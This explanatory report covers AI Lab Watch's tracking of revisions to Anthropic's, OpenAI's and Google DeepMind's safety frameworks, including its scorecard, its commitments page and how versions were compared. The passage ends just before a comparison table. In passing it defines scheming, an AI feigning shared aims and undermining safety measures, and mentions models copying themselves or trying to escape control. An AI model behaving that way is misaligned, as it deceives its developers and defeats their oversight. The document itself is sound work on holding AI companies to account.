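# AI Lab Watch's tracking of changes to the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

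## What was AI Lab Watch, and which company policies did it follow?

AI Lab Watch was a website and newsletter about what the companies building the most capable AI models were doing to keep those models safe. Zach Stein-Perlman ran it alone from April 2024 until September 2025. He recorded the companies' promises about extreme risks, such as AI helping with biological weapons or escaping human control, and commented when a company rewrote them.

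The most important promises here are in three documents: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF). Each is a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. The companies wrote these policies and can rewrite them, so to understand what a company has promised, a reader needs to know which version is in force and how it differs from the previous one.

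### One person's project

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the site as "unincorporated, unfunded, not affiliated with any orgs/people" and "just me". Michael Keenan did most of the web development. On his homepage, Stein-Perlman described himself as worried that powerful future AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe, one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

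Stein-Perlman was unsure what the site was for. In the comments under *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, a reader guessed that he meant to put public pressure on the companies, and asked whether he saw the site more as a way for people in AI safety to monitor them. He answered that the original goal had involved getting attention. Some weeks before the launch he realised that he was not on track to get it, and he went ahead largely to collect feedback on whether to continue and with what aim. Other readers urged him to make a simpler version that people would share. He thought this would take a lot of work and be imperfect, and he expected somebody else to make one soon. He said that he would keep the site up to date and that he was looking for an institutional home. The homepage was still in the first person singular in September 2025, so he probably never found one.

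Stein-Perlman's independence matters because the project compares competing companies. One reader of LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who work on AI risk, had confused him with another commenter. A second reader, in the thread under *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, said that a site comparing AI labs made more sense now that he knew Stein-Perlman did not work at Anthropic.

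### The scorecard

The most visible part of the site was a scorecard. Stein-Perlman listed actions that a company could take to improve safety, collected public information on what each company had done, and turned the result into percentages. In May 2025 he replaced the first version with one that he had redone from scratch, which he announced in AI Lab Watch's *I made a new safety scorecard*. It covered seven companies in seven categories. These are the scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) showed on 13 July 2025 for the three companies whose frameworks concern us:

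| Category | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% |
| Sharing information on risks | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% |
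| Weighted score | | 27% | 21% | 17% |

Meta had 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. "Scheming" here means an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims and undermines their safety measures to gain power. "Extreme security" means protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its code even from the world's most capable hackers.

The weighted score is the sum of the category scores, each multiplied by its weight. Two categories account for most of Anthropic's 27%: risk assessment contributes about 12 points (a score of 44% with a weight of 27) and safety research about 9.5 (68% with a weight of 14). Scheming prevention has the second-largest weight but adds less than one point. A company could therefore lead the ranking while scoring near zero in some of the areas that Stein-Perlman thought important.

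Stein-Perlman weighted each category by how much he thought it currently mattered for safety and how much its criteria could reveal. He called both the weights and the scores largely judgment calls. On LessWrong, he said he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. A reader there called it silly to give a score based on guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. Stein-Perlman defended the numbers, saying they carried a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute.

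A harder problem was that a scorecard of this kind misses whatever a company does well in private. In 2024 a commenter wrote that Google protected its assets better than OpenAI or Anthropic did. Stein-Perlman had the same impression but could find no objective criterion, based on public information, that would reflect it.

None of the seven categories is about the wording of a safety framework, so a change in a company's percentage does not measure whether the company strengthened or weakened its policy.

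### The commitments page, the blog and the forum notes

He covered the policies elsewhere on the site. On 29 May 2024 he announced a page in the Resources section that listed the companies' commitments, meaning statements that bind a company to do something, rather than aims or plans. In the announcement on AI Lab Watch, he wrote that the page, like the rest of the section, was "not connected to the scorecard", so its entries did not affect a company's percentage.

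An exchange under the launch post suggests why such a list is useful, since it shows a promise being remembered as much larger than it was. A reader praised OpenAI for a "hard commitment" of 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. The reply was that OpenAI had promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years, and that this might be quite little by 2027 because computing power was growing exponentially.

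The Resources section also had pages on the companies' integrity and on their policy advocacy. In May 2025, Stein-Perlman was building a sister site, AI Safety Claims Analysis, about the tests companies use to check their models for dangerous capabilities.

Stein-Perlman discussed revisions at length on the blog, which he also sent out as a newsletter. Its Substack archive has a post on Anthropic's rewritten RSP dated 16 October 2024, one day after the new version took effect, and a reference post on the state of such policies dated 4 November 2024. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, his review of OpenAI's new framework, followed on 18 April 2025, three days after OpenAI published the framework. It opens with links to the old and new texts so that readers could check his comparison. Other posts covered related matters outside the frameworks, such as the powers of Anthropic's Long-Term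 Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company.

He also posted directly on LessWrong, sometimes at full length and sometimes in notes of a few sentences. He published his criticism of xAI's safety framework there a week before he sent it to newsletter subscribers. The notes are quick reactions and the least formal part of the record, so it would be a mistake to give them the weight of a full review.

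The work stopped in September 2025. In a notice on a mirror copy of the homepage, Stein-Perlman states that as of that month "I'm no longer maintaining this website" and that he may return or hand it to someone else. There is no sign that he has done either. The newsletter directory entry Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* lists twenty issues. The last was a September 2025 post on the companies' policy advocacy, and nothing had followed it nine months later.

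### How a safety framework works

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023 and that the first company policy of this kind appeared that September. METR later counted twelve companies with one.

The companies follow much the same basic procedure. Each first describes, in advance, an ability that would make a model too dangerous to handle as before, which is called a capability threshold. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

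Next the company tests the model. It can give the model questions and tasks from the field, or run an uplift experiment, which compares how much progress people make with and without the model's help. It then compares the results with the threshold. If the model is clearly below it, the existing safeguards are enough for this danger and the company continues as before.

If the model has reached the threshold, stronger safeguards must be in place. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic lists classifiers (separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers), special access for trusted users who need exemptions, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security controls. The classifiers are meant to stop customers from getting help with weapons, and the security controls are meant to stop a thief from copying the model and running it without classifiers.

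According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first RSP to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level's threshold. GovAI is a research organisation that studies how to govern AI.

The three companies use different names for these parts. Anthropic called its numbered sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 stricter than ASL-2. OpenAI's 2025 framework has two capability levels, High and the more dangerous Critical. Google DeepMind calls a threshold a Critical Capability Level (CCL), so "critical" means something different in its documents than in OpenAI's.

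Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists general components that fit all three policies: identify dangerous capability levels, detect when a model reaches them, prepare measures in advance, and involve outside parties where appropriate. The last is usually the least developed. Each company sets its own thresholds, and mostly also runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards suffice. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest version, notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. The exact wording therefore matters, because a vague threshold or an undefined "adequate" leaves the decision to the people who want to release the model.

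### The versions

The dates below come from the companies. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of RSP versions and their effective dates, and Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar list of publication dates. OpenAI's dates appear on the documents themselves, which are the beta version from OpenAI (2023) and version 2 in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Framework | Version | Date | AI Lab Watch at the time |
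|---|---|---|---|
| RSP | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Not yet launched |
| RSP | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Active |
| RSP | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Active |
| RSP | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Active |
| RSP | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No longer maintained |
| RSP | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | No longer maintained |
| RSP | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | No longer maintained |
| RSP | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | No longer maintained |
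| RSP | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | No longer maintained |
| PF | Beta | 18 December 2023 | Not yet launched |
| PF | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Active |
| FSF | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Active |
| FSF | 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Active |
| FSF | 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | In its last month |
| FSF | 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | No longer maintained |

RSP 2.2 amended a footnote on which insiders the ASL-3 security standard has to guard against, while Anthropic calls RSP 3.0 a comprehensive rewrite. In RSP 3.0, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own. Stein-Perlman's reviews of the 2.x versions do not apply to RSP 3.0 because the policy is now structured differently.

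OpenAI has not published a version 3 of its framework. In May 2026 it added a separate document on legal compliance, and OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a rewrite was under way, after OpenAI's model Astra had come near the Critical threshold for cyber capability. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the model at that level but still linked to the April 2025 announcement, so version 2 seems to have been in force.

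Five revisions fell clearly within the site's active period: RSP 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, PF 2 and FSF 2.0. FSF 1.0 also appeared in those months, but it was the first version, so there was no earlier text to compare it with. Stein-Perlman's newsletter archive has full reviews of RSP 2.0 and PF 2. It has no issue between 4 November 2024 and 18 April 2025, the period in which FSF 2.0 and RSP 2.1 came out, and none on RSP 2.2. His record of those three revisions has to come from the commitments page and the forum.

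## How did it record what the companies had promised?

Stein-Perlman collected the companies' commitments relevant to AI safety and extreme risks on a single page of the site, and asked readers to send him any he had missed. When he announced the page on AI Lab Watch, he called it the best in the Resources section and said he intended to keep it up to date.

He separated promises that several companies had made together from those that one company had made alone. He quoted them in shortened form and added notes on which models a promise covered and whether the companies had kept it. The entry on the promises made to the White House in 2023 is a useful example because the full texts are public and the details matter.

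### The White House commitments

In July 2023 several companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the full text. Some of the commitments have little to do with extreme risks. The companies promised to help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, research bias and privacy, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer. The promises closest to Stein-Perlman's subject were to red-team their systems (attack or misuse them on purpose to find weaknesses), share information about dangers, protect the weights of unreleased models, reward outsiders who report problems, and publish reports on new models.

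These are long promises. The one on red-teaming has a heading, two paragraphs and a list of five topics, and much of the prose only explains why red-teaming is a good idea. Without the explanation, four separate undertakings remain:

- test models internally and with outsiders, for dangers that include misuse and national security;
- for every major public release within scope, give significant attention to the five topics, one of which is whether a model can copy itself;
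- advance research on AI safety, including on how models reach their decisions;
- publish the red-teaming and safety procedures.

Splitting a promise into clauses is useful mainly because someone can check each clause separately. A company might publish its procedures but never test for self-copying, and a single verdict on "the red-teaming commitment" would hide that.

Short quotations can easily leave out a promise's qualifications, which makes the promise look stronger than it was. For example, the phrase "major public releases" excludes models that a company uses only internally. The companies also promised to include their tests for dangerous capabilities in public reports only to the extent that it is responsible to disclose them, and each company would presumably judge that for itself.

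### Which models the promises covered

The most important qualification applies to all the clauses that mention particular models. Stein-Perlman noted it on the page: the commitments cover only models more powerful overall than the most advanced model the company already has. This is the wording of a later version from September 2023, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The July version has a different condition, and there are other differences between the two:

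| | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More powerful overall than the current industry frontier | More powerful overall than the company's own most advanced model |
| The five red-teaming topics | Significant attention to all of them | Significant attention "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case" |
| Sharing information on dangers | No legal qualification | Consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations |

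Suppose a company's best model is well behind GPT-4, and it trains a better one that is still behind GPT-4. The September condition covers the new model, so the company has to red-team it and publish a report, neither of which the July condition requires. The two conditions are nearly equivalent for a company in the lead.

In July 2023 this difference mattered for every company except OpenAI. CNAS (2023), a Washington national security think tank, called GPT-4 the best general-purpose system at the time and said the commitments would not apply to any system that was no more capable. It added that they probably would not apply to specialised systems either. Anthropic and Google signed in July, so the condition on Stein-Perlman's page seems to make their original promise broader than it was. This looks like a small slip, but it matters in a list people use to find out what a company has promised.

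Neither version covers a cheaper model that is weaker than the company's flagship, even if millions of people use it. Both also leave the meaning of "current" open. If it means current in 2023, they cover nearly every important model released since then. If it means current at the time of each release, they cover only models that set a new record, and a company could release several capable models in a row without having to report on any of them. The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 as examples of the frontier, which fits either reading.

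### Whether the companies kept them

A year after the July commitments, Stein-Perlman told the news publication Transformer, in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, that the companies had repeatedly failed to meet commitments. He also thought that most of them technically met most of the commitments, often with weak implementation. The commitments are worded so loosely that both can be true.

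The companies promised either to set up bounties, contests or prizes for reporting weaknesses "such as unsafe behaviors", or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. The second option is much easier to satisfy, because it doesn't specify which flaws must qualify for a reward. According to Transformer, the programmes of Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment while excluding jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help it is supposed to refuse. Stein-Perlman said that even a bounty excluding "many issues with models" arguably complied, but he counted OpenAI's programme as a failure because it excluded issues with its models altogether.

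He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves. The July version of the promise, at least, is specific enough to support this criticism. Meta answered that it did not test for self-replication but did assess its models' ability to carry out cyber attacks autonomously, which is arguably a precursor. Under the September version, Meta could have defended itself more easily by arguing that self-replication was not relevant to its models.

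Outsiders had much less information about the quality of the red-teaming. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, told Transformer that even where companies claimed to have done comprehensive red-teaming, nobody outside knew the results or exactly what the companies were testing for. In such cases, a note on whether a company kept its promise can contain little more than the company's own claim.

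### The Seoul commitments

Companies made another set of joint promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, including a promise to write safety frameworks. Stein-Perlman quoted the text in a separate post, *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, and commented paragraph by paragraph on which companies already complied. He described the comments as off the top of his head.

The Seoul text has the same problem as the bug bounties. The companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks of their models. A company could satisfy this by stating that no outsider takes part. They also agreed to be open about how they carried out the other promises, except for commercial information whose disclosure would do harm disproportionate to the public benefit. Each company would have to weigh that harm against the benefit, and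 it has an obvious interest in the result.

### The companies' own promises, and what happened when they dropped one

The part of the page on individual companies is harder to reconstruct than the White House entry. The best evidence comes from Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, which mentions "removed provisions" in connection with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and links those words to Stein-Perlman's page. This suggests that the framework had an entry there. The link is only weak evidence that the page marked clauses OpenAI had deleted, because the wiki's editors might have used the page only as a source for the older promises and worked out for themselves which were missing.

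The surviving examples of his work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's own promises come from his other writing. One is OpenAI's promise of computing power for its superalignment team, discussed under the site's launch post. Another is Anthropic's promise to define the tests for the next AI Safety Level before it developed models at the current one. No comparable example survives for Google DeepMind, although the company had published its Frontier Safety Framework twelve days before he announced the page.

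When Anthropic dropped a promise in a revision of its RSP, Stein-Perlman wrote a forum note quoting the passage of the company's changelog that withdrew it. Anthropic's reason was that dangerous capabilities do not naturally group into discrete levels. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of capability thresholds whenever it moved to a stricter set of safeguards. Stein-Perlman added that the sentence containing this new promise confused him. The note shows the old promise, its replacement and Anthropic's reason together, which a list of current promises would not.

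He clearly recorded removed and changed clauses in posts and forum notes, and the page may also have marked a few of them. The page probably went out of date. When a forum reader later suggested that somebody should officially track companies that backed away from their safety promises, he answered that he was tracking such things but had no up-to-date webpage on them.

### What he thought a good commitment looked like

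The post announcing the page is mostly about what companies ought to promise. Stein-Perlman started from the idea that a company that identifies a good action should announce that it is taking it and, where it can, demonstrate this. He wrote on AI Lab Watch that an announcement draws attention to the action, makes the company more likely to follow through, earns it credit, and may lead others to copy it.

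He also wanted companies to explain their plans for various situations, publicly or at least internally, and to keep these plans separate from binding commitments. This separation lets a company describe what it expects to do without being accused of breaking its word when circumstances change, and it lets readers know which statements to hold the company to. If a company writes "we will" for both, it can treat a statement as a commitment when it wants credit and as a plan when it wants to change course.

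People disagree about how dangerous AI is, and a company that expects little danger won't want to promise expensive precautions. In the post, Stein-Perlman thought such a company could still make good commitments by promising to act if particular warning signs appear. For example, a company that is sure models will never try to escape human control gives up very little by promising to stop using one that does. Safety frameworks use this idea, with a capability threshold as the warning sign.

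In the frameworks, though, it is mostly the company itself that decides whether the warning sign in a conditional promise has appeared. "Tried to escape", for example, would need a definition, because a model might do it in an artificial test designed to provoke it, and the company would then have to decide whether that counts.

Stein-Perlman proposed another kind of condition for precautions that would help if every leading company took them but would be costly and ineffective for one company alone. Under his proposal, a company would promise to take such a precaution once it had assurance that all the others would too, and would explain how it could get that assurance. Without the explanation, a company could always claim that it was still waiting for the others, and nobody could show that the condition had been met. The industry-wide recommendations in Anthropic's later RSP 3.0 are weaker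 than his proposal because they don't become binding when the others agree, as a conditional promise would.

He also listed good commitments that no company had made as of May 2024:

- to stop deploying a model once it has demonstrably tried to escape;
- anything concrete about using external auditors, for example in assessing risks before a model's release;
- protections for whistleblowers, such as never using non-disparagement agreements (contracts that forbid people to criticise the company) and never otherwise discouraging people from publishing concerns, except to protect trade secrets and dangerous information.

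The companies had promised the White House external red-teaming with independent experts, but this probably wasn't "concrete" enough to contradict the second item. The promise did not specify who the experts would be, how much access they would get, or whether their findings could delay a release.

### What a list of promises leaves out

A list of commitments leaves out good things that a company does without promising them. Google's protection of its models, which some people thought better than its competitors', may be an example. Such a list also includes promises so loose that keeping them changes very little, as with the bug bounties.

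The forum reader who wanted official tracking had imagined something like a "wall of shame" for broken promises. Stein-Perlman replied that this would discourage companies from making promises that anyone could check. He thought a company that makes several real commitments and breaks some tends to be better than one that makes none, yet only the first would appear on the wall. The reader then suggested a table with one colour for actions a company had never promised, another for those it had promised and a third for those it actually took. Stein-Perlman agreed that this was progress, but he thought almost all commitments were too weak or vague for it to help much, and that it was easy for companies to talk about what they would do in the future.

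He worried less about companies clearly violating their policies than about the policies being so weak, vague and opaque that a company could comply and still be unsafe. So he thought tracking compliance was overrated compared with asking how well prepared a company was.

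## How did it decide whether a new version was weaker?

Stein-Perlman doesn't seem to have written down a method for comparing versions of a policy. The steps and tests below are a reconstruction, mostly from his two full reviews: *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, on the October 2024 version, and the AI Lab Watch review of OpenAI's framework from April 2025. He headed the first "Initial reactions" and called his overall view in the second tentative.

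### The steps

When he thought a change mattered, he quoted the old and new clauses, said how they differed and judged the difference. Sometimes he also quoted the company's reason. He gave an overall verdict in the OpenAI review, but the Anthropic post goes clause by clause without one.

For many clauses, he did not show the old and new text together. In the Anthropic post, he compared the old and new text on the testing interval and on the procedure by which Anthropic changes the policy, but he discussed several other passages of the new text alone. In the OpenAI review, he put much of the old wording in footnotes. Readers can check the full comparisons in the posts themselves but have to open the old policy to check the rest.

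He also judged each policy against both the previous version and what he thought the danger required. He applied both standards in the subtitle of the OpenAI review, which calls the new framework "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate". So when he calls a policy inadequate, that isn't evidence that the company weakened it.

### The tests

Six questions recur in these judgments, although he never listed them:

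- Does the wording bind the company? Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators' findings "should" feed into its assessments "when available", and he thought it had missed a chance to promise more.
- Is the measure specific? He liked that Anthropic named the minimum extra training it would give a model before testing it for dangerous abilities.
- Does the company state a level of assurance, meaning how strong the evidence must be before a safeguard counts as sufficient? OpenAI wrote that safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which he thought would be equally true of any dangerous capability.
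- Who decides, and who checks? In RSP 2.0 the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. He thought a more ambitious procedure would have strong outside auditing.
- Would the policy pass the LeCun test? He thought RSP 2.0 would not, because Anthropic had replaced particular safeguards with a promise to show that its safeguards were good enough.
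- Did the company ever obey the old clause? OpenAI had promised independent audits and, according to him, ignored the promise, so he called its looser replacement "weaker but more honest".

A policy passes the LeCun test if it would still be enough when adopted by a company whose leaders did not take the risks seriously. The test is named after Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who dismisses fears of extreme risk. A policy that fails may still work well at a conscientious company, and Stein-Perlman expected Anthropic to behave quite unlike the company in the test. But the test is fair for RSP 2.0, because Anthropic wrote in it that its approach should be "exportable" and that it hoped the policy would serve as a prototype for other companies.

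Stein-Perlman changed his mind about whether a policy should name specific security measures. In the comments under the Anthropic post, he first criticised the new ASL-3 security standard for listing security themes where the old one had named some definite measures. A commenter replied that the new standard was much more specific about which attackers Anthropic had to defend against and how it had to validate its defences. He came to think it was better for a company to promise a result and leave the means open, because nobody knew yet which measures would work best, so promising particular ones would waste resources. He added that strong versions of such a promise require external auditing.

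### The testing interval, clause by clause

In RSP 1.0, Anthropic promised to test its models for the dangerous capabilities of the next safety level "after every 4x jump in effective compute", even in the middle of training, and also "every 3 months".

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If Anthropic used twice as much computation with algorithms that were twice as efficient, effective compute would rise fourfold. The calendar rule covered the ways developers can make an already trained model more capable, such as fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), better prompts, or software that lets the model use tools. Anthropic had no good way to measure these improvements, so it used the number of months that had passed instead.

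RSP 2.0 sets out two stages of testing. Anthropic promised to "routinely test models", starting with a preliminary assessment "as needed" to check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A model counts as notably more capable if its effective compute has risen at least fourfold, or if six months' worth of other improvements have accumulated. If so, Anthropic does a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise no further testing is necessary, though the Responsible Scaling Officer can still order it.

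Stein-Perlman called the word "routinely" problematic because the six-month limit has an effect only when somebody does a preliminary assessment, and Anthropic did not say how often that would be. He gave an example in the comments on *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. If "routinely" means at least once every two months, Anthropic could do a preliminary assessment 5.5 months after the last comprehensive one, find that six months have not passed, and do nothing more. It could then do the next preliminary assessment at 7.5 months and start a comprehensive assessment only at that point, a month and a half after the limit, without having broken any rule.

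If preliminary assessments are *d* months apart, the gap before a comprehensive one can be almost 6 + *d* months, or almost eight months when *d* = 2. Anthropic gave no value for *d*, so the policy has no fixed maximum. The fourfold rule has the same weakness, since Anthropic would notice the rise only when it checked. RSP 2.0 also allows time for the testing and the decision, which should "ideally" finish within about a month of the model reaching the "notably more capable" standard.

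Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it moved from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent testing ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods. On its website, it also disclosed that it had finished its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It said the delay had let its staff get better at eliciting the model's abilities, which improved the evaluations. By Anthropic's account, it had come close to obeying the old clause, and a longer interval could plausibly improve the tests. This is a reason for six months but not for the word "routinely", because Anthropic could have set a firm limit of six months.

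The comments on the post were mostly about what Anthropic had meant. One commenter found the complaint contradictory because Stein-Perlman had described a six-month rule and then asked for one. Another thought the change was meant to set when evaluations start instead of when they finish. Under the old text, each round had to finish within three months of the last, which is awkward if nobody knows how long a round will take. This commenter assumed that "routinely" was loosely worded by accident and that Anthropic intended to start testing at the six-month mark, but conceded that, strictly speaking, one could no longer say that Anthropic would do a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

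Stein-Perlman agreed that "the intention is surely no more than 6 months" and was not very worried that Anthropic would test too rarely. He was annoyed mainly because vague wording made it harder to say "Anthropic has clearly committed to X" when comparing companies, and also because of the LeCun test. He invited Anthropic to write that it would do a comprehensive assessment at least every six months until it updated the policy.

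Stein-Perlman was right about the text, though the commenters were probably right about the intention. The difference matters because, under a footnote in RSP 2.0, Anthropic will resolve unintentional ambiguities by following the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the CEO, and will aim to clarify the wording in the next update. So the company's leaders would decide what "routinely" means. If a competitor promised tests "at least every six months", an outsider could say it had made the firmer commitment, even if both companies tested equally often.

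Anthropic has acted on similar complaints. After RSP 3.0 came out, readers noted that a threshold about AI doubling the rate of progress could also be read as doubling the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1.

### Weaker on paper but acceptable

Stein-Perlman called the new testing clause weaker than the original and, a few lines later, wrote that six months "seems fine for now". Calling the clause weaker is a judgment about the text, but whether six months is fine depends on how dangerous the models of October 2024 were.

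A longer gap between tests does harm only if a model can become dangerous during the gap. Companies can guard against this with a safety buffer, which allows for how much better a model might do with improved testing methods or later enhancements. If a model is below the threshold even with the buffer included, the company can wait before testing again. Stein-Perlman did not accept Anthropic's claim that it had probably drawn out most of what its models could do. But he thought there was little risk that better methods would have put them over a threshold in the last round, so he could tolerate the longer gap.

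He expected this to change. Once models are closer to being dangerous and progress is faster, he wrote, people should be uncomfortable with a company that relies on tests from the last six months instead of testing the final model before release. But he also thought that testing before release delays the release and gives the company a reason to rush the tests. Anthropic had made much the same argument against the three-month interval. A longer interval between tests therefore doesn't always make a policy weaker.

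"Fine for now" was a judgment about October 2024. Someone applying the same reasoning to a later model would have to reassess how far that model was from the thresholds.

### Why adding up the changes doesn't work

Some removals are improvements, but a simple count of the clauses that a company removed, weakened and added would record them as lost protections. For example, OpenAI's first framework had a category for "unknown unknowns", or dangers nobody had thought of yet. In the AI Lab Watch review, Stein-Perlman was glad to see it go because it had never made sense and OpenAI had ignored it.

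An addition can also loosen a policy. In a new footnote to RSP 2.0, Anthropic reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the idea was fine but wanted different conditions. The old policy already had an exception for extreme emergencies, so anyone keeping a count would also have to decide whether the footnote was a new exception or a change to the existing one.

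Even a single edit can be hard to count. The edit to the testing clause could be one change or three. It changed three months to six, added the word "routinely" and, on one commenter's reading, replaced a deadline for finishing with a date for starting, which may be an improvement.

Clauses also affect one another. Stein-Perlman accepted Anthropic's less specific safeguards partly because it is hard to work out the exact measures in advance. But he said this made the procedural checks "super important", and he found them weak. The loose wording would have worried him less if an outside auditor had been required to approve the safeguards.

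A new version can also drop a promise that the company never kept. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the new framework because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, though he was happy overall to see the update. Stein-Perlman discussed what seems to be the same promise, or a closely related one, and said OpenAI had ignored the part about fine-tuned versions. If he was right, dropping it changed little about how OpenAI tested its models. It was still a loss, because critics could no longer hold OpenAI to the promise.

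Someone at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, called RSP 2.0 weaker and vaguer than the old policy. A reply in the comments on RSP 2.0 compared four parts of the policy separately, with mixed results. According to the reply, the threshold for AI research ability was weaker, the threshold for weapons was not really weaker, the deployment standard was weaker but not hugely, and the security standard was no weaker, though both versions of it were quite vague. Whether the policy became weaker overall depends on how much each part matters.

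### Changelogs and redlines as a check

A changelog is a company's own list of changes between versions, and a redline is a copy of the text with the changes marked. Both can show whether Stein-Perlman missed or misread something. A changelog also gives the company's reasons, which readers cannot get by comparing the texts.

Anthropic's changelogs are useful but incomplete. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic promised to "record any differences from the prior draft in a change log". That document's own changelog has eleven entries, which Anthropic introduced as "the most notable changes". The entry on testing gives the old and new intervals and the reason for the change. It does not mention "routinely", the word Stein-Perlman objected to, and no entry covers the footnote about competitors.

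The labels can also mislead. Under the heading "Clarified ASL-3 and ASL-2 security threat models", Anthropic reported that it had removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against two kinds of attack, so a reader who only skimmed the headings would miss the removal. One of the attacks was distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first one's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic said it removed the commitment because these models had not reached potentially harmful thresholds.

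Anthropic's website is a less complete record of changes than the changelog inside the policy. For example, Anthropic dropped its promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, and the website's summary of RSP 2.1 mentions only the replacement. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a May 2025 article in Obsolete, reported that the main version history on the website did not explicitly flag the removal. The changelog at the end of the policy included the passage withdrawing the promise, which Stein-Perlman quoted in his forum note. Obsolete updated the article to say that a redline linked on the same page as the version history also discussed the change.

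The date of this removal is uncertain. The changelog places the whole change in version 2.1, from March 2025, but a commenter on Stein-Perlman's October 2024 post already thought that RSP 2.0 had dropped the requirement. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic still promised to add thresholds for ASL-4 but gave no date.

Redlines mark every change, whether or not the company thinks it notable, but Anthropic has published them for only some versions. In May 2025 a critic of RSP 2.2 noted that a redline was available only for the most recent change. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two big rewrites. A redline of a complete rewrite might not help much, because it would be mostly crossed-out and new text. Someone would still have to work out which new clause replaced which old one, as Stein-Perlman did for a few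 clauses.

A redline also shows only the changes from one version to the next, so a reader who wants to know what became of a promise from 2023 has to follow it through every version since. Anthropic's changelog is more convenient for this because it keeps the old entries. The changelog in version 3.4, from July 2026, goes back to version 1.0.

The summaries companies give when they announce revisions are the least useful check. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" the risks. Stein-Perlman thought this phrase meant almost nothing, because OpenAI had not explained how much evidence would be enough.

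## What did it conclude about Anthropic's revisions of 2024 and 2025?

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) three times while AI Lab Watch was active. Stein-Perlman accepted most of the changes he discussed in RSP 2.0 (October 2024), though he often wanted firmer wording. He regretted several small losses in RSP 2.1 (March 2025). He doesn't seem to have published a verdict on RSP 2.2 (May 2025), although another critic objected to it strongly.

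### RSP 2.0, clause by clause

In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic called the new version more flexible and nuanced. It also said it was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

The table compares the two versions, covering clauses that Stein-Perlman discussed and some that he didn't. He didn't sort the changes into categories, so labels such as "removed" and "weakened" come from comparing the texts. The table leaves out the testing interval, which he called weaker but fine for now.

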